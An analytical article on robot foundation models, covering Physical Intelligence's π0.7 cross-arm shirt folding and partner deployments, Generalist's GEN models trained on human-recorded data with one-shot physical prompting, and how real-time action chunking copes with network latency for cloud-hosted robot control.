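Physical Intelligence hasn't confirmed that the Pi API serves π0.7. If it does, it would be useful to know whether customers also get this image model and which kinds of prompt the API accepts.

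### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

In the most striking π0.7 result, two UR5e industrial arms folded shirts even though the model had no folding demonstrations from those arms. The UR5e arms are much longer and heavier than the small arms used in the demonstrations, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. Operators using the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which suits the larger arms better, so it was doing more than replaying the small robot's movements.

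For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. They had plenty of experience with the small robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts with no warm-up. As in the robot's tests, the shirt started flat on the table, and an attempt succeeded only if it earned all six points, three for the folds and three for the quality of the result.

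| | Average share of points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators, first attempts on the UR5e | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The experiment is too small to establish that the two success rates are as close as they appear. With 30 attempts, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 91%. The text doesn't give the number of robot attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 30 comes to 80.6%, so the results may have been weighted or the number of attempts may have been different. The operators would also have improved with an afternoon's practice. Still, the comparison establishes that the transfer worked about as well as a skilled person's first try, which is surprising for a machine that nobody had taught to fold.

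Heavy industrial arms are awkward to steer remotely, so recording demonstrations on them is slow and costly. A company that can record a task on cheap, light arms and run it on heavy ones saves most of that cost. However, the model had other UR5e recordings to learn from, but there might be none for a customer's unusual robot.

π0.7 had more trouble with new tasks than with new robot arms. When the researchers asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a job for which they had collected no demonstrations, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the high-level policy on records of those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as it had with coaching. Nobody had to steer the arms at any point, so this could be an easier way to teach a robot a sequence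 of movements that it can already make separately.

It is hard to know how new such a task is, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The paper reports that a long search of the training data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related public data from another type of arm. It also reports that success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks, against 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The lower rates are good enough for a first attempt, but a business would still need to fine-tune the model.

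### Laundry and parcels

The best evidence of the models doing paid work predates π0.7. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published accounts by two partners, Weave and Ultra, of using π0.6 at customer sites. Both companies used fine-tuned versions of the model and employed remote staff who could step in when a robot had trouble. As partners, they had an interest in presenting the work favorably.

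Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. The company measures autonomy as a share of total working time. That share rose significantly from π0.5 to π0.6, and RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts it at 92%, a figure it attributes to Sergey Levine. At that rate, each robot needs a person for about five minutes an hour, so one person could look after several robots if they didn't all need help at the same time.

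Weave also counted interventions per full load of laundry. Its remote specialists step in to make sure the final folds are presentable, so the count depends partly on how neat they think a shirt should be.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, where the items vary a lot and the packaging bends. One of them ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, but Ultra doesn't define the measure. If it is a share of time, as at Weave, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. It could also be a share of orders. RoboHorizon reports a packing rate of 165 items an hour, so 3.6% of the items in an eight-hour shift would be nearly 50 that needed a person's help. It is also unclear whether the 165 includes items that a person helped to finish.

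Both partners also tested adding their recordings to Physical Intelligence's training data for the shared model, before any fine-tuning. For Weave, this halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's robots packed more items per hour. These gains came on top of those from ordinary fine-tuning, which is the service Physical Intelligence advertises for the Pi API. To get similar additional gains, a new customer might have to let Physical Intelligence train the shared model on its recordings too.

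## How do Generalist's GEN models work, and can one demonstration replace training?

Unlike Physical Intelligence, Generalist builds its models almost from scratch and trains them mainly on recordings of people handling objects with no robot present. It released GEN-0 in November 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026. Over those nine months, the new data needed for a simple task fell from hours to minutes, and GEN-1.5 can attempt some tasks after a single demonstration.

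### Recording people instead of robots

Generalist collects its data with wearable pincers, or "data hands", which record images and small movements while people work, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface, a research project in which people washed dishes and picked things up using handheld grippers fitted with GoPro cameras. Generalist makes both the recording device and its robots' grippers, so it can make them similar. When someone opens a jar with the device, the recording shows roughly what the robot's gripper would have to do.

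The main attraction is cost, because each extra wearer needs only a cheap device rather than the working robot a teleoperator needs. Generalist's *physical commonsense* argues that the recordings are better too. Remote control involves delays and gives operators little sense of touch, so they place one finger at a time and move stiffly. People using the handheld devices can feel what they are holding, and have knitted, peeled potatoes and painted miniatures with them. The recordings also capture small recoveries, such as setting a heavy object down to get a better grip. Generalist is arguing for its own method here, but it is plausible that tasks like knitting are harder through a teleoperated robot.

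Generalist took a while to find people to wear its devices. In Automated's interview *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026), Barry, Generalist's co-founder and chief technology officer, recalled mailing the devices out with instructions as vague as "Do whatever you can think of." Many people were too confused to take part. Generalist now works with partners who train their own workers. Some wearers earn extra money for recording a job they already do, and others are paid to wear the device while doing whatever they like.

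By November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings, about 27 times what Physical Intelligence had itself collected for π0, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. The total had passed half a million hours by April 2026.

These recordings show where a gripper went but not how a particular robot arm should bend to get it there, and a person's arm can reach places that a robot's can't. Generalist reports that it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, so GEN-1 has to learn about the robot while learning its first task on it. However, the GEN-0 announcement had listed robots among the company's collection equipment, and the GEN-1.5 announcement doesn't repeat the claim about robot data.

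The model can also pick up people's mistakes. Barry described robots that always missed an object once before grasping it, because the people in the recordings had often missed and tried again. Nothing in the data marked the miss as unwanted. Physical Intelligence deals with this by labeling recordings for quality and mistakes. Generalist has sometimes fixed a fault by recording more of the right behavior. When a robot couldn't stuff a hose into a foam pad properly, Barry spent about two hours recording the one missing action, trained a model overnight and had it working the next day.

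### Why start from scratch?

*beyond world models* (Generalist, 2026) reports that the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. Generalist argues that roboticists borrowed models trained on web images and text because they had too little robot data, and that a company with half a million hours of data no longer has that reason. Barry said a model has limited capacity, and for handling objects he would rather use it for knowledge of friction and contact than for Wikipedia.

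The remaining 1% counts slightly against this view, because performance got worse when Generalist once tried removing it. The company had less data then, and Barry suspects the borrowed part is now unnecessary, but as of the interview nobody had repeated the experiment.

Leaving out web data may also have a drawback. RT-2 could move a can to Taylor Swift's photograph because it had learned from web images. GEN models also take language as input, but Generalist's published tests cover handling objects, not recognizing celebrities or working out what counts as trash.

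A single GEN model handles both sensing and movement, as *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out, with no separate action expert like π0's. Generalist calls this arrangement Harmonic Reasoning and describes it as an interplay between continuous streams of sensing and acting, but has explained little else about it. There is no equivalent of π0's flow-matching equations to examine, so outsiders have to judge the GEN models mostly by their results.

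### GEN-0 and the scaling law

Researchers who train language models can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that this is also true of robot models, provided they are large enough. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, which Generalist calls ossification, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist measured how closely each model could predict the next recorded action in a long task left out of the training data.

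For the main experiment, the company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned every copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Different people had recorded the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so the model couldn't do well by memorizing a room. Copies with more pretraining made smaller errors on all 16 sets. Generalist fitted the errors with a power law:

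*L*(*D*) = (*Dc* / *D*)^*α*

Here *D* is the number of movement recordings in the pretraining data, and *L* is the error on a given set of tasks after fine-tuning. *Dc* and *α* are constants fitted to the results for that set. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−*α*. If *α* were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and ten times the data would cut it by about 21%. Halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Under a power law, the error keeps falling as the data grows, but each further reduction of the same size takes far more data than the one before.

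Generalist uses the formula to estimate how much data a customer's job will need. In one example, it predicts the error that a model pretrained on a billion recordings would have on a workplace task that involves sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes.

The formula can't hold indefinitely because it implies that prediction error can shrink toward zero. People button shirts differently, so no amount of data will let the model predict exactly which movement comes next. Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee that the robot will button the shirt, since a policy can be accurate for nine seconds and let go of the collar in the tenth.

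Generalist tested the trend on real robots, using blind comparisons between models. When models were fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task data, those with more pretraining had higher success rates. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. GEN-0 made new tasks easier to learn, but it still needed many examples to do them reliably.

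The kind of data also mattered. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from three partners, some with recordings of set tasks and others with recordings of people doing anything they liked. On real-world applications, prediction error differed by only about 4% between the best and worst datasets. The dataset with the highest prediction error there also scored best on reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a model for proposing movements unlike the recorded ones.

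A model that has learned several good ways to pick up a shirt will often predict a different one from the one the person used in the recording. Generalist found that such models can be better starting points for reinforcement learning, which needs alternatives to try, while models that do well on both measures tend to be better for ordinary fine-tuning. It concluded that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. The comparison doesn't include the size of each dataset, so readers can't check the claim about volume.

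### GEN-1 and the 99% result

The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) reports that Generalist launched GEN-1 on 2 April. The headline result was an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for "previous models". Generalist showed GEN-1 doing six tasks but charted success rates for only three, and the averages for those three match the headline figures.

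| Task | Uninterrupted run | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 times | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | Over 200 times | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 times | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 times | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 times | Not given | Not given | Not given |
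| Sorting auto parts into kits | Over an hour | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The "previous models" are all versions of Generalist's own GEN-0. The company reports the length of each run but not the number of attempts used to calculate each percentage.

The two right-hand columns are the best evidence for pretraining, because they compare GEN-0 with a version of itself that had none. With pretraining, the average rises from 19% to 64%. GEN-1's further rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because Generalist added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model as well as more pretraining. Generalist describes GEN-1 as a system more than a model, and doesn't report how much each part contributed.

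GEN-1 was also about three times as fast as GEN-0 on two tasks. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, whereas GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Generalist timed the folding from first touch to finished box. GEN-1 packed a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist attributes the speed partly to practice, which let the robot become faster than its demonstrations, and partly to pretraining on data from people working at their natural pace.

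*TWIRL* notes that box folding is the only task that both Generalist and a competitor have attempted. Folding 86 T-shirts in a row is a different achievement from π\*0.6 folding unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home. *TWIRL* also raises the question of how many tasks Generalist tried before it had these results. The company acknowledges that some tasks didn't reach 99%, but doesn't say whether that was one in ten or most of them. Even a 99% success rate may not be enough, because a robot that folded a box every 12 seconds would still fail about three times an hour.

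Each result required only about an hour of robot data, but the tasks may also have needed other data. In July 2026, Generalist adapted GEN-1 to unusual tools, including a power screwdriver, tongs and a vegetable peeler. Samantha Castellanos, a mechanical engineer at the company, told Mitchell that her team had recorded between 2 and 80 hours of people using each tool, and then collected between 4 and 80 minutes of data on the robot. Generalist didn't specify in its launch announcement whether it had prepared the GEN-1 launch tasks the same way. If it did, the hour of robot data came on top of hours of human recordings.

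GEN-1 also did things that nobody had demonstrated. In one video, someone used a hockey stick to knock a washer askew in the robot's grip, and the robot straightened it in midair with its other hand. Such cases are hard to verify when there is too much training data for anyone to watch, but Barry gave an earlier example from a smaller dataset. The team had taught a robot to pick up a small bag with its left hand and shake it, and on one attempt it used its right hand instead. Andy Zeng, another co-founder, was sure that someone had recorded it that way, but he watched every minute of the recordings for the task and found no such demonstration.

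### How physical prompting works

Generalist started pretraining GEN-1.5 at about the same time as GEN-1 and simply left it running, for more than eight months in all. As the model improved, the team tried fine-tuning it with fewer and fewer gradient steps. A gradient step is one round of adjustment to the model's parameters *θ*:

new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × ∇*L*(*θ*)

The gradient ∇*L* shows how the error on the example data changes with each parameter, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of adjustments to learn a task. GEN-1.5 needed hundreds, then tens, and eventually one. The team then tried making no adjustments, leaving *θ* unchanged and giving the model the demonstration as part of its input.

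Say the task is to twist the lid off a jar. Someone does it once with the handheld grippers, which takes eight seconds. The recording contains the images, the other sensor readings and the path of the grippers. An engineer places it in the model's 30-second input, called its context. The other 22 seconds hold the robot's latest observations, with new ones replacing the oldest.

The model outputs a new trajectory for both arms, because the jar in front of the robot stands in a different place from the one in the recording and replaying the recorded path would miss it. The trajectory has 100 positions per second, at least twice as many as π0 outputs. As the arms move, the model uses new images to correct the movement. If the gripper slips off the lid, the robot can try again.

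Language models work in a similar way when a user gives them an example. If the prompt contains a question about who wrote a play, the answer, and then a question about a novel, the model will usually reply with an author. GPT-3 made this ability famous in 2020. Generalist suggests the comparison itself, noting that GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% on a wide range of language tasks with one example and up to about 65% with around 100.

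| Method | Data for each task | Gradient steps | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical prompting | One demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% | Average of ten tasks |
| Minimal fine-tuning | One minute | 1 | 66.5% | One task |
| Brief fine-tuning | Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% | Average of ten tasks |

The middle row covers only one task, so it doesn't show that one gradient step generally beats a prompt. Generalist reports that prompting sometimes did better than one to five steps on the same data. The two averages have standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points. Generalist doesn't make clear whether these describe the differences between tasks. If they do, most of the prompted tasks succeeded between about 50% and 70% of the time.

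Prompts also worked in some cases that would be difficult for a simple copying mechanism. In the test that combined two demonstrations, the robot supplied the movements between unzipping the pouch and taking out the money, including grasps in neither recording. The simulator recordings worked as prompts even though the pretraining data contained no simulations.

### The brush, the banana and the dustpan

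The most widely shared GEN-1.5 demonstration used fine-tuning rather than physical prompting. Generalist trained the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. The team then replaced the brush with a banana, which the robot used as a brush. When given a dustpan, the robot instead got the block onto the pan, lifted the pan and tipped the block into the bowl. Li describes the robot using its other hand to push the block onto the pan.

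The robot had about 50 examples of the task but no examples of the tools. To find out whether the model had seen a dustpan used like this in pretraining, Generalist searched 1,891,392 recorded scenes and found nothing very similar. But the search compared written descriptions of the scenes, so it could easily have missed a dustpan used that way in a recording labeled "tidying the garage".

In another test, after one gradient step on putting a block in a bowl, the robot was given a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. It removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. Generalist found that the robot improvised more often with fewer gradient steps, presumably because more training makes the model follow the demonstrations more closely. But more training also makes the robot more reliable at the task, so a business has to trade reliability against improvisation.

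Improvisation can also be unwelcome. Some models that had learned only to place one block in one bowl went on to sort blocks by color, but a factory may need parts kept in the order they arrived. Generalist wrote about GEN-1 that emergent behavior can be a liability and that the company needs better ways to steer its models toward what users want.

### What the first accounts left out

Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* criticizes Generalist's announcement on X for omitting the tasks, the hardware, the amount of training data, the success rates and any comparison with earlier systems. It recommends treating GEN-1.5 as a capability claim until those details are available.

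This is a fair description of the X post, but Generalist's longer technical post adds some of the missing details. It gives the average success rates and names several tasks, including opening zippers and jars, putting a marker in a cup and taking money from a wallet. It also shows that the company uses "generalization" to mean handling new object positions and sizes, different hands and unfamiliar tools.

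Other parts of the complaint are still valid. The text doesn't identify the robot, though *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (Фокин, 2026) describes a stationary two-armed machine working at a table. Generalist doesn't say how much training data GEN-1.5 used in total or how many attempts the averages are based on, and it compares its own methods with each other, not with another company's model. As Li observes, all the main figures come from Generalist, which hasn't released enough for anyone to reproduce them.

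The company's claim to be first also needs qualifying, because robots had learned from single demonstrations before. *ICLR* (2026) describes two earlier systems: ICRT, which takes a teleoperated demonstration as its prompt, and Vid2Robot, which takes a video of a person. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) explains that models of this kind had learned to use demonstrations because researchers trained them to. Generalist says that it did no such training and that the ability emerged from predicting what people do next.

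Even that has a partial precedent. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) lists a 2024 experiment in which Di Palo and Johns converted demonstrations into sets of points and gave them to an ordinary language model. Generalist acknowledges decades of earlier work, some of it by its own team, and claims only to be the first it knows of to get the effect across a broad range of physical tasks without restricting the objects or sensors.

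### Does the prompt teach a skill or select one?

A 12-second recording of someone opening a jar contains very little information about friction, grip or how stuck lids behave. Li argues that the recording can't teach a robot to grasp from scratch and can only show it what to do now. Generalist largely agrees, writing that adaptation is "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

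The distinction affects what a user can expect. If prompts only select skills, the chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(the model selects the right skill) × P(that skill works)

Suppose that a robot with a jar in front of it and no prompt has a 30% chance of trying to open the jar, rather than lifting it or pushing it aside, and that 62% of its attempts succeed. It then opens the jar about 19% of the time (0.30 × 0.62). A demonstration that raises the chance of trying to 95% brings the overall success rate to 59%, the same as Generalist's average. Even a perfect demonstration couldn't raise it past 62%, because making the robot better at opening jars requires training the model.

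These numbers are invented, but the team could run the same ten tasks with no prompt, or with a demonstration of something else, and measure how far the success rate falls. The published results don't include a control like this. The omission matters because some scenes make the task almost obvious. There aren't many things to do with a closed pouch and two grippers, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of human activity might open the pouch without a prompt.

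*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a related test on language models. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that the models rely mostly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and much less on which answer goes with which question. The equivalent test for a robot would be a prompt that shows the right objects with the wrong movements. If the robot still opened the jar, it wasn't learning much from the movements in the prompt.

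Generalist also cites as evidence for selection that ten gradient steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. It takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges existing knowledge. But ten small steps can't change the parameters much on any task, so the figure is low partly because there were so few steps. The stronger evidence is that such a small change was enough to reach 83%.

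Nobody knows for certain why pretraining produced this ability. The recordings are continuous stretches of ordinary work, which is repetitive. Someone who has just tightened one bolt usually tightens the next, so a model trained to predict people's movements learns to use the last few seconds as a guide to what comes next. A physical prompt takes advantage of this by giving the model a false recent past. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia (a Generalist investor), suspects that the ability comes mainly from repetition and recovery from mistakes in the human data, according to Li.

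Fan also cautioned that success with one demonstration depends on how far the task is from the training data. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this. It shows that, in a simplified, exactly solvable model, how well the model learns from examples in its input depends on how closely the new tasks match the training tasks. The model does linear regression, which is very different from opening jars, but the principle seems likely to carry over.

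Generalist writes that it didn't engineer the ten tasks into the pretraining data and chose its prompts "without regard to the pretraining data distribution". The tasks could still appear in the data, and it would be very surprising if a dataset this large, much of it from people's homes, contained no zippers or jar lids. The company, which already has a tool for searching the scenes, could test Fan's point by scoring each task for its similarity to the nearest recordings and checking whether the model succeeds less often on less similar tasks.

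For a developer, one demonstration can replace training for a first attempt at a short, simple task that resembles things people commonly do. The towel robot might be a good candidate if the fold is short enough, because the model's training data probably includes a lot of laundry and the demonstration only needs to show which fold is wanted. One demonstration is less likely to be enough for a job with an unfamiliar tool. In Generalist's *towards machines with a thousand hands*, fine-tuning GEN-1 for new tools changed its parameters by 2.5% to 11.4%, with a power screwdriver requiring more change than tongs. That was a different model with much longer training, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GEN-1.5's 0.15%. But Castellanos's first screwdriver model didn't work at all until she trained it for longer.

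## How can a model in a data centre control a moving robot?

A model in a data center can control a moving robot because each of its replies contains about a second of movement, called an action chunk. The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Joining consecutive chunks is hard because the model computes each one from camera images that are out of date by the time the chunk arrives.

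### One control cycle

At the start of each cycle, the towel robot's own computer collects an image from each camera and reads the joint positions. It shrinks the images and sends them to the server with the joint positions and the instruction to fold the towel. The model uses flow matching to turn noise into an action chunk, which the server sends back to the robot. A controller on the robot then carries out the actions in order. Physical Intelligence's chunks have 50 actions for one second of movement, so a new action starts every 20 milliseconds. Between actions, the controller keeps adjusting the power to the motors so that the joints reach the positions the model specified.

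Every stage takes time. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports timings for π0.5 running on a graphics card in the same building as the robots, with a wired connection.

| Stage | Stationary robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 97.4 ms | 96.9 ms |
| Network | 6.9 ms | 21.2 ms |
| Resizing images | 1.4 ms | 11.2 ms |
| Other | 3.0 ms | 9.7 ms |
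| Total | 108.8 ms | 139.0 ms |

Running the model accounts for most of the response time. A distant data centre would increase the network delay, although a faster chip there might offset some of the increase.

Suppose the round trip takes 150 milliseconds. That is seven and a half actions, so the robot is halfway through its eighth action when the new chunk arrives, and the new chunk can take over only from its ninth. In general, the delay in whole actions is

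*d* = *δ* / Δ*t*, rounded up

where *δ* is the round-trip time and Δ*t* is the length of one action. The first *d* actions of every new chunk are useless, because the time for them has already passed.

Some delays aren't part of the round-trip time, and a faster network wouldn't fix them. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes measurements by one of the Pi API's early users, on its own robot and graphics card. The timestamps from the robot's cameras differed by 5 to 30 milliseconds. During teleoperation, the robot's arms trailed the operator's controls by about 67 milliseconds, so each recording paired a command with a slightly old arm position.

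### Pauses and jerks

The simplest approach is to finish one chunk, wait for the next and then move again. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports that the company did this in all its measured tests of π0 and π0.5. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives a formula for how much it slows a robot down:

actions per second ≈ *S* / (*L* + *S*Δ*t*)

Here *S* is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk, and *L* is the round-trip time in seconds. If the towel robot uses 25 actions from each chunk and waits 0.15 seconds for the next, it carries out 25 / (0.15 + 0.5), or about 38 actions a second instead of 50, and stands still for nearly a quarter of the time. In *vla.cpp*'s test, an industrial arm designed for 20 actions a second slowed from 17.7 to 5.0 as the round trip lengthened from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds.

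The pauses can also cause mistakes. The operators who recorded the demonstrations didn't pause twice a second, so the training data has no examples of how a half-lifted towel moves when the arms suddenly stop.

The robot can avoid pausing by requesting the next chunk early and switching as soon as it arrives, but then the two chunks may disagree. Suppose the old chunk was taking the gripper to the towel's left corner, and the new one, generated from different noise, takes it to the right corner. If the old chunk puts the gripper 4 centimeters left of center at the switch and the new one puts it 4 centimeters right, the arm has to move 8 centimeters in 20 milliseconds, a speed of 4 meters a second. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jump but, as with averaged demonstrations, sends the gripper to the middle of the hem.

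### Real-time chunking

Physical Intelligence's solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose the robot requests a chunk after 25 actions, when it has 25 left. It assumes the new chunk will take as long to arrive as the slowest of the last ten, which in this example is the time it takes to carry out eight actions. The robot will carry out the next eight actions of the old chunk while it waits, so the method fixes those as the start of the new chunk. The model then generates the rest to follow smoothly from them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph.

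The method does this during flow matching. At each step the network receives the unfinished chunk *x* and outputs a direction *v*, from which the algorithm estimates the finished chunk:

*Â* = *x* + (1 − *τ*)*v*

It compares *Â* with the old chunk, multiplies each difference by a weight *w*, and works backward through the network to find a change in *x* that would shrink the weighted differences. It adds this correction to *v* before taking the step. The correction has a maximum strength because the movements became erratic without a limit.

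The weight is 1 for the eight fixed actions and 0 for the last 25, which extend beyond the old chunk. For the 17 in between, it is

*w* = *c*(*eᶜ* − 1) / (*e* − 1)

where *c* falls in equal steps from 17/18 to 1/18. The ninth action gets a weight of 0.86, the 17th gets 0.19 and the 25th gets 0.002. If only the first eight counted, the new chunk could match them and then swerve to the other corner. The weaker pull on the next 17 keeps the gripper on course but leaves room for a correction if, for example, the new images show that the towel has slipped.

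When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the chunk's first eight actions and continues from the ninth. The method works on existing models without retraining, but its extra calculations increased π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

### Tests with added delay

Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two-armed robots: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of crumpled laundry and putting dishes in a sink. To simulate a larger model or a distant server, they added 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay. They made ten attempts for each combination of task, method and delay that they tested. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time.

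The experiments measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time it took. Real-time chunking's throughput didn't drop even with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, which brought the mobile robot's total to more than a third of a second. The throughput of robots that paused between chunks fell steadily as the delay grew. Averaging chunks failed completely at both added delays, because the arms shook enough to trigger their protective stop.

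Robots using real-time chunking also made progress earlier when the researchers left the pauses out of the timing, which suggests that the method led to fewer mistakes. The clearest evidence came from the candle task, the only one that didn't allow another try, where these robots had a much higher final score than the robots that paused.

These are good results, but they come from the company that developed the method, and the network was unusually steady, with a delay that typically varied by only two or three milliseconds. On a less reliable connection, a chunk that arrives later than forecast has to join the old one at a point where the two match less closely. If the new chunk takes more than half a second, the robot uses up its 25 remaining actions and stops.

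An outside test was less encouraging. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, ran π0.5 with real-time chunking on two cheap arms that had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The arms succeeded 80% of the time with the model on a small workstation nearby. When the researchers added network delay that averaged only 10 milliseconds each way but varied a lot, success fell to 70%. If they made 20 attempts here, as they did for each task in their main tests, the difference is only two attempts. A faster chip brought the rate back to 80%.

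### Training the model for delay

Physical Intelligence later trained a model to continue an old chunk without any correction at each step. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave the model the correct first few actions of each demonstration chunk and trained it to generate only the rest. They varied the number of given actions at random from 0 to 10, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

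With the model on a remote server, the new method had a total delay of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method. The two methods were about equally successful and fast at making espresso and building boxes, and both were faster than pausing. In simulation, the new method was better at delays of two actions or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones.

The drawback is that the developer has to choose the range of delays before training. If the Pi API uses this method, a customer's 250-millisecond round trip could fall outside the range that Physical Intelligence trained for. Chef Robotics trained its own model in a similar way but included the camera and arm delays it had measured. Together with requesting chunks early, this cut the jump in speed between chunks by 64.9%.

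*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) brought back the gradual weights that the training method had dropped. In simulation, one version solved 80.9% of tasks, close to the 81.5% solved without them, and another made movements about 9% smoother at long delays.

Steady delays are easier to train for than variable ones. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) reports that computing time on the same hardware rarely varied by more than the time it takes to carry out one action. The network therefore probably causes much of the variation in a hosted service. The robots in those experiments held back chunks that arrived early so that the delay was always eight actions, or 267 milliseconds. A hosted service could do the same if a longer average delay is acceptable.

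### When the object moves

Real-time chunking makes the arm's movement smooth, but the robot still acts on old camera images. Old images matter little when the object is still, like a towel lying on a table. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks with moving objects, using a version of π0.5 trained on stationary ones. When the objects barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. But when the robot had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimeters a second, a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. The same delay had less effect on picking up a moving bowl, where success fell from 86.5% to 74%.

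In those tests the robot paused while it waited. Keeping it moving restored most of the lost success on two other tasks, dropping a package into a moving basket and opening a drawer in a moving cabinet. It didn't reliably help with the plate when the delay was 200 milliseconds, because the plate moves 2 centimeters in that time and the bowl has to land within a zone about 3 centimeters wide.

More frequent requests can help when the delay is short. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a robot that requested a new chunk 20 times a second put the bowl on a faster plate 70% of the time. With no delay but only four requests a second, it succeeded 51.5% of the time. A hosted service would have to do five times as much computing to handle 20 requests a second instead of four, and the customer would presumably pay for it.

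### On the robot or in the cloud?

Running the model on the robot isn't necessarily faster. Wen and colleagues compared four setups for a plate moving at 7.5 centimeters a second, using measured computing times and assumed network delays. They chose the best way of requesting chunks for each setup.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
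| Nearby server over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, five requests a second per robot | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Data center over a slow connection | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby server did best because its chip was much faster than the robot's and the network added little delay. Pohland and colleagues found a similar pattern with real arms. The arms succeeded 80% of the time with either a data center chip or an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a powerful computer for robots. With an older Jetson Orin, which took 440 milliseconds to produce each chunk, they succeeded only 30% of the time because they kept running out of actions.

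An onboard computer also drains the battery. Pohland and colleagues considered a mobile robot with a 216-watt-hour battery that uses 30 watts for its motors and sensors. With a 6-watt computer that only relays data, it could run for about six hours, several hours longer than with a powerful computer on board. Remote chips are also easier to share. One data centre chip produced chunks for four robots in 158 milliseconds, while a Thor took 144 milliseconds for one. Physical Intelligence also prefers hosted inference because it doesn't want its models limited to what a mobile robot's computer can run.

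Running the model in a data centre makes the robot dependent on the network. Lossless video from the three cameras in the tape test took about 100 megabits a second of upload capacity, so ten such robots would need about a gigabit a second. Compressing the video reduced the success rate. A robot can send less data by transmitting images only when it requests a chunk, but it still needs a reliable connection. Physical Intelligence mentions the network problems at its early users' sites only briefly, and doesn't specify whether the connections were slow, unsteady or dropping out, which would each need a different remedy.

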